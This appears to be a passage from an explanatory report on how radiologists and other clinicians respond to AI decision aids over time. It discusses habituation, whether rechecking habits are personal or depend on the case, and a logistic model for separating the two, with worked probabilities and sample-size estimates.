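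Wang and Baiocchi examined 274 trials of decisions made with algorithmic help and found that only 51 measured how the effect changed with exposure or what remained after people lost access. They used an AI tool to search and screen the literature, and one of them checked and often corrected the data it extracted. A negative habituation effect could have different causes, such as people beginning to copy the AI or to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Click logs or eye tracking throughout the trial could provide evidence that doesn't depend on memory.

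### Habits and responses to a case

If radiologists have stable habits in how they reach decisions, a hospital could train the ones who rarely recheck. But if how they decide depends mainly on the case, the hospital would do better to change what the software shows on cases where radiologists tend to go wrong.

Some habits seem to be personal. The earliest eye-position study in medical imaging, from 1963, found that people had their own ways of searching X-ray images, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. In the 2023 sepsis study, some clinicians ignored the AI in every decision, but those who negotiated with it did so in only about half of their decisions. The cancer doctor left every lung dose unchanged but moved close to the AI's recommendation for a liver patient.

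How a doctor responds to AI suggestions can also change over time. Radiologists rejected the clot detector's flags much less often after the first year, although the group of radiologists also changed. Wang and Baiocchi's classes allow for such change, since a doctor who overrules a suggestion when new to the software might follow the same suggestion after using it for months.

Sales and Pane show how to separate a person's tendency from the effect of the task. In their model, the probability that a student asks for a hint is

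1 / (1 + e^−(*η* + *δ*)),

where *η* is the student's general tendency to ask and *δ* reflects how often students ask in that section of the course. If both are zero, the student asks on half of the difficult problems. Raising *η* to 1 increases this to 73 percent, and raising *δ* to 1 as well increases it to 88 percent. They classed about 30 percent of the students as frequent users of hints.

The same model could describe how often radiologists recheck an image after disagreeing with the AI. It assumes that each person's tendency stays the same over time and across sections, which researchers would have to check. They could measure how often each radiologist rechecks in half of the cases and see whether that predicts how often she rechecks in the other half. None of the medical studies described here has reported such a test.

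Estimating how often one person rechecks after disagreeing with the AI would take many cases. A radiologist who rechecks after half of her disagreements in the long run could, by chance, recheck after anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent of any 20 of them. If she disagrees with the AI on one scan in five, she would have to read about 100 scans to produce even those 20.
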